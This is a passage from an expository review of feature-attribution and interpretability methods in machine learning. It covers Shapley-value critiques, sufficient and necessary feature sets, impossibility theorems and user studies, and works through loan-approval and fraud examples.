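- **Choosing an intervention.** A counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which affects the prediction but not the outcome. Our applicant could raise the lender's estimate by 200 by inventing another bill of 200, without becoming any better at saving.

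### The model still computes with the suppressor

One could reply that the bill deserves a non-zero score because the model does add it. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on a model can be useful, for example in debugging, but they consider that influence insufficient. Like Hooker and Mentch, they object that changing only one of two correlated features produces unrealistic inputs.

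This objection is good if we want to know about bills in the world, but weaker if we want to know about entries on a form, because people can change entries one at a time, as Janzing and colleagues pointed out. If a software fault set every bill to zero, the lender would underestimate the savings of everyone who had paid one, so someone checking the system needs to know that it depends on the bill field.

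Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to find the features a model uses and remove the rest. A method with the statistical association property would give the bill no importance, so the developer might delete it. With the distributions above, the best model without the bill would explain only half the variation in usual savings. The property is therefore not necessary for every kind of diagnosis, although a non-zero score does not show what the feature is for.

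Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the property is also not enough for choosing interventions. A method may rate last month's savings as important because they are related to the applicant's usual savings. But paying 100 into the account would raise the recorded savings without changing the applicant's habits.

### Two features that matter only together

The exclusive-or function creates a harder problem for the statistical association property. Suppose there are two countries, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the card and the seller are from different ones:

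$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ record whether the card and the seller are foreign. Half of all cards and half of all sellers are foreign, independently of each other. Like the two coin tosses in Candès and colleagues' example, both features are marginally null, so a method with the property must give each of them zero, although together they determine the outcome.

This is a reason not to require the property for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genes, which explanation methods might reveal. If neither gene is related to the disease by itself, a method with the property would miss both. The three methods based on a feature's covariance or average output, which correctly ignored the suppressor, also give zero to the card and the seller. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept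 that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

Exact cases like this are probably rare. If a share $p$ of sellers is foreign, the fraud rate is $1-p$ for foreign cards and $p$ for domestic ones, so the rates are equal only when $p = 1/2$. At $p = 0.6$ they are 40% and 60%, which is easy to detect. But when $p$ is close to 1/2, the difference is so small that a study may need a very large sample to find it. Exact suppressors are probably rare too, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real ones to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome.

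The causal null in Raskutti and colleagues' framework has the same blind spot. If we made every card foreign, half of all payments would still be fraudulent, so by their formula the card's country is causally irrelevant. They nevertheless list exclusive-or features as causally relevant in their simulations. This matches intuition, because for any one payment, changing the card's country and keeping the seller fixed always changes whether the payment is fraudulent. The formula misses this because it averages over sellers. The verdicts on the two examples are:

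| Definition | Bill | Last month's savings | Card's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Marginal | Irrelevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Conditional | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Risk-based, with a rich class of predictors | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Causal, averaged over the population | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal, with the other features held fixed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |

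Only the last definition distinguishes the bill from the card's country, and no definition based on data alone could always separate a suppressor from an exclusive-or feature. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let $X_1 = Y \oplus X_2$. Here $X_2$ is a suppressor because it affects $X_1$ but not $Y$. Yet $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2$ also holds, every combination of values is as common as in the fraud example, and the best model is the same. A method that uses only the data and the model must therefore give the same scores in both cases, although $X_2$ affects the outcome in only one of them.

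Martin and Haufe add the missing causal knowledge to Shapley values. Their method measures how much observing a feature changes the expected outcome when we set the features already in $S$ by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

It then averages these changes with the usual Shapley weights. If we set last month's savings by hand, they no longer depend on the bill or on usual savings, so the bill can't help us interpret them. The bill therefore gets 0 and savings still get –25. For a fraudulent payment, the card and the seller get 1/4 each, which is right because both affect the outcome. In the version with scrambled coin tosses, when $Y = 1$, $X_1$ gets 1/4 and $X_2$ gets 0.

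The method can also correct a misleading sign. In simulated medical data, a high body mass index made diabetes more likely, but ordinary Shapley values counted it as evidence against diabetes. Body mass index also raised blood sugar in the simulation, so when a patient's blood sugar is high, a high body mass index offers an explanation other than diabetes. Martin and Haufe's scores had the expected sign. The statistical association property does not address this error. Body mass index is related to diabetes by itself, so any non-zero score satisfies the property, even one with the wrong sign.

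However, the scores no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and the analyst has to know which variables cause which. The researchers could recover the causal graph from the data in simulations with linear relationships and non-normal noise, but they note that this is generally difficult and often requires expert knowledge.

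## Do the definitions agree, and can one score satisfy them all?

Our applicant had an adequate income, a clean credit history and a guarantor, and the lender approved the loan. The definitions give these verdicts on the three features:

| Definition | Income | Clean history | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence, with the decision as the outcome | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
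| Interpretability Randomization Test | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | In both sets | In one set | In the other set |
| Contrastive sets, here also the actual causes | Enough alone | Only with guarantor | Only with history |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Conditional independence concerns all applicants, while the other rows concern only this approval, so the guarantor can be relevant in the first row and have a p-value of 1 in the second. Income's p-value of 0.5 seems to conflict with the other rows because the randomization test measures how surprising the approval is, not whether it depended on income.

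History and guarantor appear in different sufficient sets but in the same contrastive set. These results can't conflict, because each collection of sets determines the other. Responsibility and Shapley values both rank income highest, but they divide the credit differently because only Shapley values depend on how common each feature value is.

The verdicts on this loan are therefore compatible, as long as each is stated with the question it answers. Some researchers have gone further and looked for one quantity that underlies several definitions.

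### Sufficiency as a common unit

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues measure both notions as probabilities. For a condition $c$ and an outcome $y$, they define

$$PS(c, y) = P(f(Z) = y \mid c), \qquad PN(c, y) = P(c \mid f(Z) = y).$$

The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the share of inputs meeting the condition that also have the outcome. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the share of inputs with the outcome that also meet the condition. Four of the eight possible loan applications have an adequate income, and the lender approves three of those four, so income has a $PS$ of 3/4. All three approved applications have an adequate income, so its $PN$ is 1. A clean history has a $PS$ of 1/2 and a $PN$ of 2/3.

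For a yes-or-no model, the restricted prediction $f_S$ is the probability of sufficiency for $S$, meaning the probability that the model still approves when we keep only the features in $S$. Each term in the Shapley formula is then how much adding a feature raises that probability. For example, adding history to income raises the probability from 3/4 to 1. Each p-value in SHAP-XRT corresponds to one of these terms.

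A Shapley value averages these changes, which hides the differences between them. For example, history's value of 1/12 combines gains of 1/4, 1/8 and 0. Watson and colleagues prefer to list the smallest conditions whose $PS$ reaches a threshold, and to report what share of outcomes the list covers. With a threshold of 1, the list for our applicant's approval has two conditions, "income and history" and "income and guarantor". Each covers two of the three approved applications, and together they cover all three.

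Shapley values also have a partial link to conditional independence. Suppose the model predicts the average outcome and we fill in absent features conditionally. If a feature is independent of the outcome given the features in $S$, it adds nothing to the restricted prediction for $S$. But a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome also adds nothing, even though the outcome depends on it. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the restricted prediction with a measure of information, such as how uncertain the outcome remains once we know the features in $S$. A feature then contributes nothing to $S$, for any input, exactly when it is independent of the outcome given $S$.

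This equivalence holds for one set $S$ at a time, but a Shapley value averages over all such sets. A duplicate feature, such as the permanent job that always coincides with an adequate income, can therefore have a positive Shapley value even though it is null given all the other features.

### Mixing sufficiency and necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, build both notions from restricted predictions. A set $S$ is sufficient, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if keeping it nearly reproduces the prediction. It is necessary if removing it brings the prediction nearly back to the baseline $f_\emptyset$, the average output when we know nothing about the input:

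$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) = |f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) = |f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon.$$

They then look for a set of at most $\tau$ features that minimises a mixture of the two distances,

$$\Delta_\alpha(S) = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S),$$

where the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 (only necessity counts) and 1 (only sufficiency counts). If the smallest value is $\epsilon$, the set is sufficient within $\epsilon/\alpha$ and necessary within $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. For our applicant, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 3/8:

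| Features in $S$ | $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| History and guarantor | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Income and history | 0 | 1/8 |
| Income and guarantor | 0 | 1/8 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

History and guarantor together form a contrastive set, but they are far from necessary in this sense. If we know only that the income is adequate, the chance of approval is still 3/4, well above the baseline of 3/8. A contrastive set needs just one alternative that reverses the decision, while this kind of necessity requires the chance of approval, averaged over all alternatives, to fall back to the baseline. With no tolerance, only the full set of three features meets that requirement.

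The word "necessary" therefore has two meanings here. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and in this example only income does. Kelly and Chockler use the word for any minimal set of features whose masking changes the label, such as history and guarantor together.

With a limit of two features and any $\alpha$ above 0, {income, history} and {income, guarantor} tie for the best score, so we still can't use the mixture to choose between our applicant's two sufficient sets.

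Bharti and colleagues also prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the tolerance $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the prediction and the baseline, and at least one of the sets keeps its property when we add any other features. Suppose the sufficient set keeps its property and the two sets have no feature in common. Removing the necessary set then leaves the whole sufficient set in place, so the restricted prediction must be within $\epsilon$ of both the prediction and the baseline. This is impossible because they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. The argument is similar if the necessary set keeps its property instead. For our applicant the distance is 5/8, so the result covers tolerances below 5/16.

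If a sufficient set stays sufficient and a necessary set stays necessary when we add features, their union is both sufficient and necessary within the same tolerance. If the two sets have $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ features and overlap, their union has at least $\max(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ features and fewer than $\tau_1 + \tau_2$. For example, with a tolerance of 1/8, income is necessary and income with history is sufficient, so the union contains two features, income and history.

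The link to conditional independence holds only if the model outputs the true average outcome, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, and we fill in removed features from their true conditional distribution. Sufficiency then means that the features outside $S$ barely change the expected outcome once we know those in $S$. Necessity means that the features outside $S$ reveal little about the expected outcome by themselves. Both statements compare averages for one input, so they are weaker than the conditional independence that Candès and colleagues test, which concerns whole distributions in a population.

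The link to Shapley values treats $S$ and the remaining features as two players in a game. The payoff for a set is minus the distance between its restricted prediction and the real one. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the Shapley value of $S$ in this game satisfies

$$\phi_S \ge |f(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| - \Delta_{1/2}(S),$$

so a set with a small mixed distance has a Shapley value close to the whole gap. If income and history play against the guarantor, both sides equal 9/16. But the game has only two players, and its values do not determine how income and history should share their credit.

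The researchers searched for small sufficient sets and small necessary sets in brain scans that a network had classified as showing a haemorrhage. The sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them, since one visible haemorrhage can be enough for a positive result. The necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage. On 20 scans, existing tools such as integrated gradients often found small sufficient sets, but none found small necessary ones. The researchers had optimised their own method for necessity, so it had an advantage in this comparison.

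In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the prediction to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. If the network reports a haemorrhage whenever its output is above 0.5, this masking would not have changed the diagnosis. This could mislead a clinician who takes "necessary" to mean that the diagnosis would have been different without that set.

The researchers also studied a network that recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient sets contained only the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new faces still smiled, because the dimples and eyes still showed a smile. The necessary sets also included the dimples and eyes, and when the researchers regenerated these along with the mouth, half the new faces had no smile.

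On two tabular datasets, the selected features changed considerably as $\alpha$ moved from 0 to 1. The mixture combines sufficiency and necessity in one formula, but the analyst still has to choose how much weight to give each and which reference distribution to use.

### Scores for features that no explanation needs

Sufficient sets and Shapley values can also differ on whether a feature matters at all. For example, the lender refuses an applicant who has an adequate income but no clean history and no guarantor. Lacking both is enough for refusal at any income, so the only minimal sufficient set is history and guarantor. Income is not in it, yet its Shapley value is 5/24. The other two features have Shapley values of –7/24 each.

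*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) set out several mismatches of this kind, and its authors, Huang and Marques-Silva, regard them as errors in the Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, then checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no inputs. The last column below divides their counts by the total number of predictions:

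| Mismatch | Rules with at least one case | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

Here "larger" means larger in absolute value. The most serious mismatches are much rarer among predictions than among rules, because a rule counts if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Small rules chosen without regard to their use may also be a poor guide to trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in rules with any number of yes-or-no variables, but it does not establish how common such rules are.

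*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a two-feature example to show how a relevant feature can score zero. We can picture the example as an electricity price. Customers on a fixed tariff always pay 1 per unit. Customers on a variable tariff pay 1.5 at peak times and –0.5 at other times, when they earn money by using surplus power. All four combinations of tariff and time are equally common, so the average price is 0.75.

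A customer on the fixed tariff uses power at a peak time and pays 1. The tariff alone determines this price, so the time is irrelevant. If we learn the tariff first, the expected price rises from 0.75 to 1. If we learn it after the time, the expected price falls from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the tariff scores 0, while the time scores 0.25.

The refused applicant's income has a positive score because it counted in favour of approval, while the other two features counted against it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that this difference in sign explains the apparent error, because the income helps neither to guarantee the refusal nor to change it. In 11.65% of the rules, they also found irrelevant features with larger scores than relevant ones of the same sign.

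Another objection was that the early examples used only yes-or-no features and outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answered it with similar cases among models with several classes and publicly available decision trees. To address the possibility that the two measures are not comparable, they also proved that a minimal change that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. But such a change is a contrastive set, which contains only relevant features. The result follows from the definition of relevance, so it does not show independently that the Shapley values are wrong.

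The null-player property does not settle the argument either, because the refused applicant's income adds 3/8 when we learn it first. A score of 5/24 is therefore a correct summary of how income moved the average prediction, and the only mistake would be to conclude that a different income could have changed this refusal. The examples are important because this misreading of Shapley values is common, but they do not refute the values themselves.

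### Repaired scores and their limits

In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues blame the restricted prediction for the mismatches and keep Shapley's way of averaging. They replace $f_S$ with a function that is 1 if $S$ is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. In each order of arrival, the feature that completes a sufficient set then gets all the credit:

| Prediction | Ordinary Shapley values | Repaired values |
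|---|---|---|
| Approval: income, history, guarantor | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Refusal: income, history, guarantor | 5/24, –7/24, –7/24 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Electricity price: tariff, time | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |

They prove that a repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. They also prove that we get the same scores if we start from contrastive sets and use a function that is 1 when changes to the features in $S$ can alter the prediction. One score can therefore agree with both kinds of set about which features matter.

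*The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that the repaired scores need only a way to check whether a set is sufficient, so they apply to many kinds of model. But those checks can take a lot of computation. For one class of logical circuits, a computer can find ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time, but finding the repaired ones is NP-hard.

A repair that takes less computation is to run the usual SHAP software on a new target, which is 1 when the prediction matches the original and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with several classes, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. But for a yes-or-no model, the new target is either the old output or its opposite, so this version can change only the signs of the scores, and the refused applicant's income would still get a non-zero score.

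The strict repair also discards information. It gives the refused applicant's income a score of 0, although income was the only part of the application in the applicant's favour. The scores always add up to 1, whatever the size of the prediction, and do not depend on how common any feature's value is. Someone who wants to know what helped the application would learn more from the ordinary values.

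Other scores start from the same sets and divide the credit differently. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) excludes the Shapley value because calculating it requires more than the minimal sufficient sets, and uses voting-power indices instead. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also connects feature importance with voting power. One voting-power index, Deegan–Packel, divides the credit equally among the minimal sufficient sets and then equally among the members of each set. For our approved applicant, income gets 1/2, and history and guarantor get 1/4 each. These scores differ from the repaired Shapley values, although both methods start from a complete and correct account of which sets are sufficient.

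A list of scores for single features cannot replace the minimal sufficient sets. Suppose one lender approves anyone with a payslip and a bank statement, or a deposit and a guarantor. Another approves anyone with a payslip and a deposit, or a bank statement and a guarantor. An applicant has all four. The four features are interchangeable under each rule, so any method that scores interchangeable features equally gives all four the same score. The second rule is the first with "bank statement" and "deposit" swapped, so that score is also the same for both lenders, even though a payslip and a bank statement guarantee approval only at the first.

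The repairs have not ended the dispute. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still calls the use of Shapley values in explanations a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### Can a score predict what a small change would do?

A refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant's value" and "the output falls". The user must choose using only the scores.

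Their main theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

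For any such method and any way of choosing between the hypotheses, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among the models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the lowest among those for which the second is true. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 1/2 for each, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

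The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference distribution includes some values outside the range the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside this range with different straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem doesn't cover the yes-or-no fields on our lender's form, but it would cover an income in pounds.

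A model that predicts repayment from income alone shows why the theorem holds. By completeness, the score for income is the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2. Whether the prediction is rising or falling at the applicant's income, we can keep the score at 0.2 by adjusting the predictions for much richer people until the average is 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

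They cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe, and the electricity tariff shows it more simply.

A worst case over all possible networks may not resemble the networks people train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing when used to predict which direction of change raised the output or which features affected it most. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

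These results are compatible with the LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which marginal Shapley values worked well. That experiment reset features to their averages, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked about changes close to the original value.

They propose defining the question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. The lender can enter several slightly higher incomes, keep the other fields the same, and see whether the prediction improves. For an extremely small change, the gradient also gives a reliable answer. A direct search takes more computation when the question involves many features at once, but it measures what the user wants to know.

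### Must a ranking change with the model?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns global rankings of features when several models fit the data about equally well. They want a ranking to be:

- faithful: if a model's importance scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking;
- stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce;
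- complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. The theorem is that no ranking has all three properties if two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable one must put the same feature first for both models, so it contradicts one model's scores. A computer has checked this proof.

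The two lenders are such a pair, because one lender's rule uses adequate income, the other's uses a permanent job, and these two fields always match in the data. Marginal Shapley values rank the fields in opposite orders for the two lenders, so no single ranking can be faithful to both rules. Conditional filling avoids the contradiction by ranking the fields equally.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is close to its assumption, since a fixed ranking can't match two rankings that differ. How much it matters in practice depends on how often models rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets when they retrained models with different random seeds. They calculate that two retrained models will order a pair of interchangeable features differently half the time.

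Their estimates of how unequally a model treats correlated features are less dependable. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, they derive that the dominant feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times another's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in their simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the impossibility theorem does not depend on them.

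They average the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models to get a stable ranking, and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features the training procedure tends to favour. It is less suitable for an auditor who must find out whether a particular lender's rule uses income or a permanent job, because the auditor's ranking should change if the lender replaces one rule with the other.

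## Does a formally correct explanation make a model interpretable to people?

We can check whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction, or caused it, without showing the set to anyone. The earlier definitions do not mention the person using the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted formal criteria only as stand-ins for what people can do with an explanation, and other researchers have since tried to include the person receiving it in the definition.

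### How much does the recipient gain?

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, start with a recipient who already makes predictions, with some errors. The recipient can be a person or another program. A procedure that gives the recipient $M_T$ some information $I$ is δ-interpretable if

$$e_{M_T(I)} \le \delta \, e_{M_T},$$

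where $e_{M_T}$ is the recipient's expected error before receiving the information and $e_{M_T(I)}$ is the error afterwards. A smaller δ is better, and a value above 1 allows for information that makes the recipient worse.

Suppose someone wants to predict our lender's decisions and knows only that it approves three of the eight possible applications. The best guess is always "refuse", which is wrong for 3/8 of them. Information about the rule reduces the error:

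| What we tell the recipient | Error afterwards | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 1 |
| Nobody gets a loan without an adequate income | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| An adequate income and a clean history guarantee approval | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| The same, and so do an adequate income and a guarantor | 0 | 0 |

The recipient must also be able to use the information. Someone who can consider only one field at a time has an error of at least 1/8, so telling them about both sufficient sets is no better than telling them about income alone.

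Dhurandhar and colleagues' main example is predicting medical costs. The recipient was a linear model that sorted diagnoses into 32 groups, with an average error of 103.64% of the average cost. A more complex model with 264 groups had an error of 96.52%. Adding 19 of the finer groups, picked by a selection procedure, to the linear model reduced its error to 95.83%, so δ was 95.83/103.64, or about 0.925. In another example, an engineer at a semiconductor factory read a list of at most four rules, noticed a problem with gas flows and fixed it. The share of faulty wafers fell from 20% to 19%, so δ was 0.95.

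A procedure can meet this definition by giving useful information, whether or not that information is faithful to a model. Dhurandhar and colleagues even allow a procedure that has no complex model to explain and only gives good advice. Unfaithful information is less of a problem when the recipient's task is to predict the model's own output, as in the loan example, because a false statement about the model usually causes errors in those predictions.

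### A user and a model reasoning in parallel

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, compare the model's reasoning with the user's. In their example, a model looks at the digits zero and one. Its first input is 1 if the digit is a one, its second is 1 if the digit is red, and it outputs 1 for an even number. For a zero that is not red, there are two ways to get an answer:

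1. Run the model on (0,0), which gives 1, and translate this as "even".
2. Translate (0,0) as "not a one and not red", and let the user work out that the digit is a zero and therefore even.

The answers match. The model is interpretable to this user if they match for every input $x$:

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)),$$

where $m$ is the model, $h$ is the user's reasoning and $\tau$ translates the model's values into the user's terms. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. It depends on a good translation. If we translated both values of the first input as "one", the user couldn't tell the two digits apart.

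A user who has heard about only one of the lender's sufficient sets may think every borrower needs a clean history. This user would wrongly predict a refusal for (1,0,1), an applicant with an adequate income and a guarantor but no clean history, and would be right about the other seven applications. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the rule is partly interpretable to this user.

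They also point out that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so it matters what help the user may have. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises this issue for an older definition, under which a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. Most of modern science is uninterpretable under this definition if the user may not use tools. But if any tool is allowed, the user could run a copy of the network and predict every output without understanding anything.

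Checking inference equivariance directly takes one comparison for each possible input. The lender's form needs eight comparisons, but black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels need $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. At a billion comparisons a second, the check would take about 40 trillion years. We can test a sample instead, but agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

To solve this, Barbiero and colleagues look for a few concepts that contain all the information relevant to the output. If the output is conditionally independent of the pixels given five yes-or-no concepts, we need only 32 comparisons between the concepts and the output. However, someone must first show that the five concepts are enough, and for an ordinary neural network this can be as hard as the original problem. It is easier if developers build the model so that its output can depend only on the concepts.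 Even then, the model has to recognise the concepts in the pixels as a person would, and developers usually train it to do so on a sample of labelled images.

### Conditions on what the user can follow

A later paper by an overlapping group, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, concludes that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. It adds three conditions:

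- Information invariance: the model keeps the information that matters for the task and discards the rest.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's, so that "red" means the same to both.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

The paper calls these conditions and inference equivariance "symmetries" because each requires something to stay the same when the description changes. It illustrates inference equivariance by comparing a student, who can only add up points for each input, with a researcher, who can also adjust the total when both inputs are 1. The student can follow our lender's rule because we can write it as a score of this kind. But no such score reproduces the rule that a payment is fraudulent when exactly one of the card and the seller is foreign. The researcher can reproduce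 it by giving one point for each that is foreign and deducting two when both are. The fraud rule is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

The paper takes as given the class of models that a user can reason about. We would have to find out by experiment which models real people can reason about, and the answer may change as people get training or become tired.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from explicit assumptions about the user, who has a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power. Each concept must mean the same in the model as it does to the user, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. For example, if the model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change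 the classification. Different assumptions about the user would lead to a different theory, much as different postulates lead to different geometries.

Developers can penalise violations of these requirements during training or design a model that cannot violate them. The researchers built language models this way that performed as well as comparable opaque ones. This is evidence that the requirements need not reduce accuracy, but it is not evidence that people understand the resulting models better.

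### Is a universal definition possible?

Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) states that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. The usual argument for this view is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) describes interpretability as a person's capacity to understand how a predictor makes decisions on a given task by considering only the predictor itself. Because this capacity varies between people and subjects, the paper argues that interpretability eludes restrictive definitions.

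*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* replies that three of its four conditions refer to a user, so a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another under the same definition. This seems right. "Too heavy for this person to lift" has a single meaning, even though the objects it applies to depend on the person.

But Murphy's objection still holds in part. We can't use the formula to judge whether one model is more interpretable than another until we specify the user, and we can't derive a doctor's or loan officer's abilities from mathematics. The paper also concedes that there is no agreed formal definition of some properties people associate with interpretability, such as simplicity. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a definition that leaves the user unspecified counts as universal.

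### Does correctness help people predict a model?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. They showed curves to 200 people with university degrees. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part that supposedly mattered but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley.

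The researchers simulated the classifier, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They assigned each participant to one of four levels of correctness, and lowered correctness by moving the highlighted area sideways. At 70%, for example, 70% of the highlighted area covered the part that mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

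| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Could describe the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% reduced accuracy by 14.6 percentage points (0.76 standard deviations), and lowering it from 100% to 55% reduced accuracy by 16.5 points (0.87 standard deviations). The effect of lowering it from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

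Correctness mattered, but even with perfect heatmaps, some participants became very accurate while others stayed close to guessing. Some also predicted well but described the wrong pattern, which supports the view that people can predict accurately without understanding. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

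The experiment used one kind of error, and the random parts of the curves may have made a perfect score impossible. Every participant also saw a heatmap, so we can't tell how much better the heatmaps were than no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this last problem by having judges predict a language model's answers to altered questions with and without the model's explanation, and measuring the improvement.

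Earlier studies found a weaker connection between correctness and understanding. According to Baer and colleagues, a study that used several image tasks found no clear relationship between standard measures of correctness and how well people could predict what a model would do. In some of its data sets, people given more correct explanations made worse predictions. But the study compared explanation methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise what is in a picture without help. The new experiment avoids both problems.

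### Rules or weights?

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with lists of linear-model weights as explanations in a study of 340 participants, some of whom saw a mixture of both. Each branch of a decision tree is a set of conditions that guarantees the tree's prediction, much like a sufficient set. Each explanation approximated a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms from six attributes.

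Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases. For 40 more, they tried to reverse its prediction by changing one attribute as little as possible. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. These were the clearest differences between the two formats:

| Task | Success with rules | Success with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
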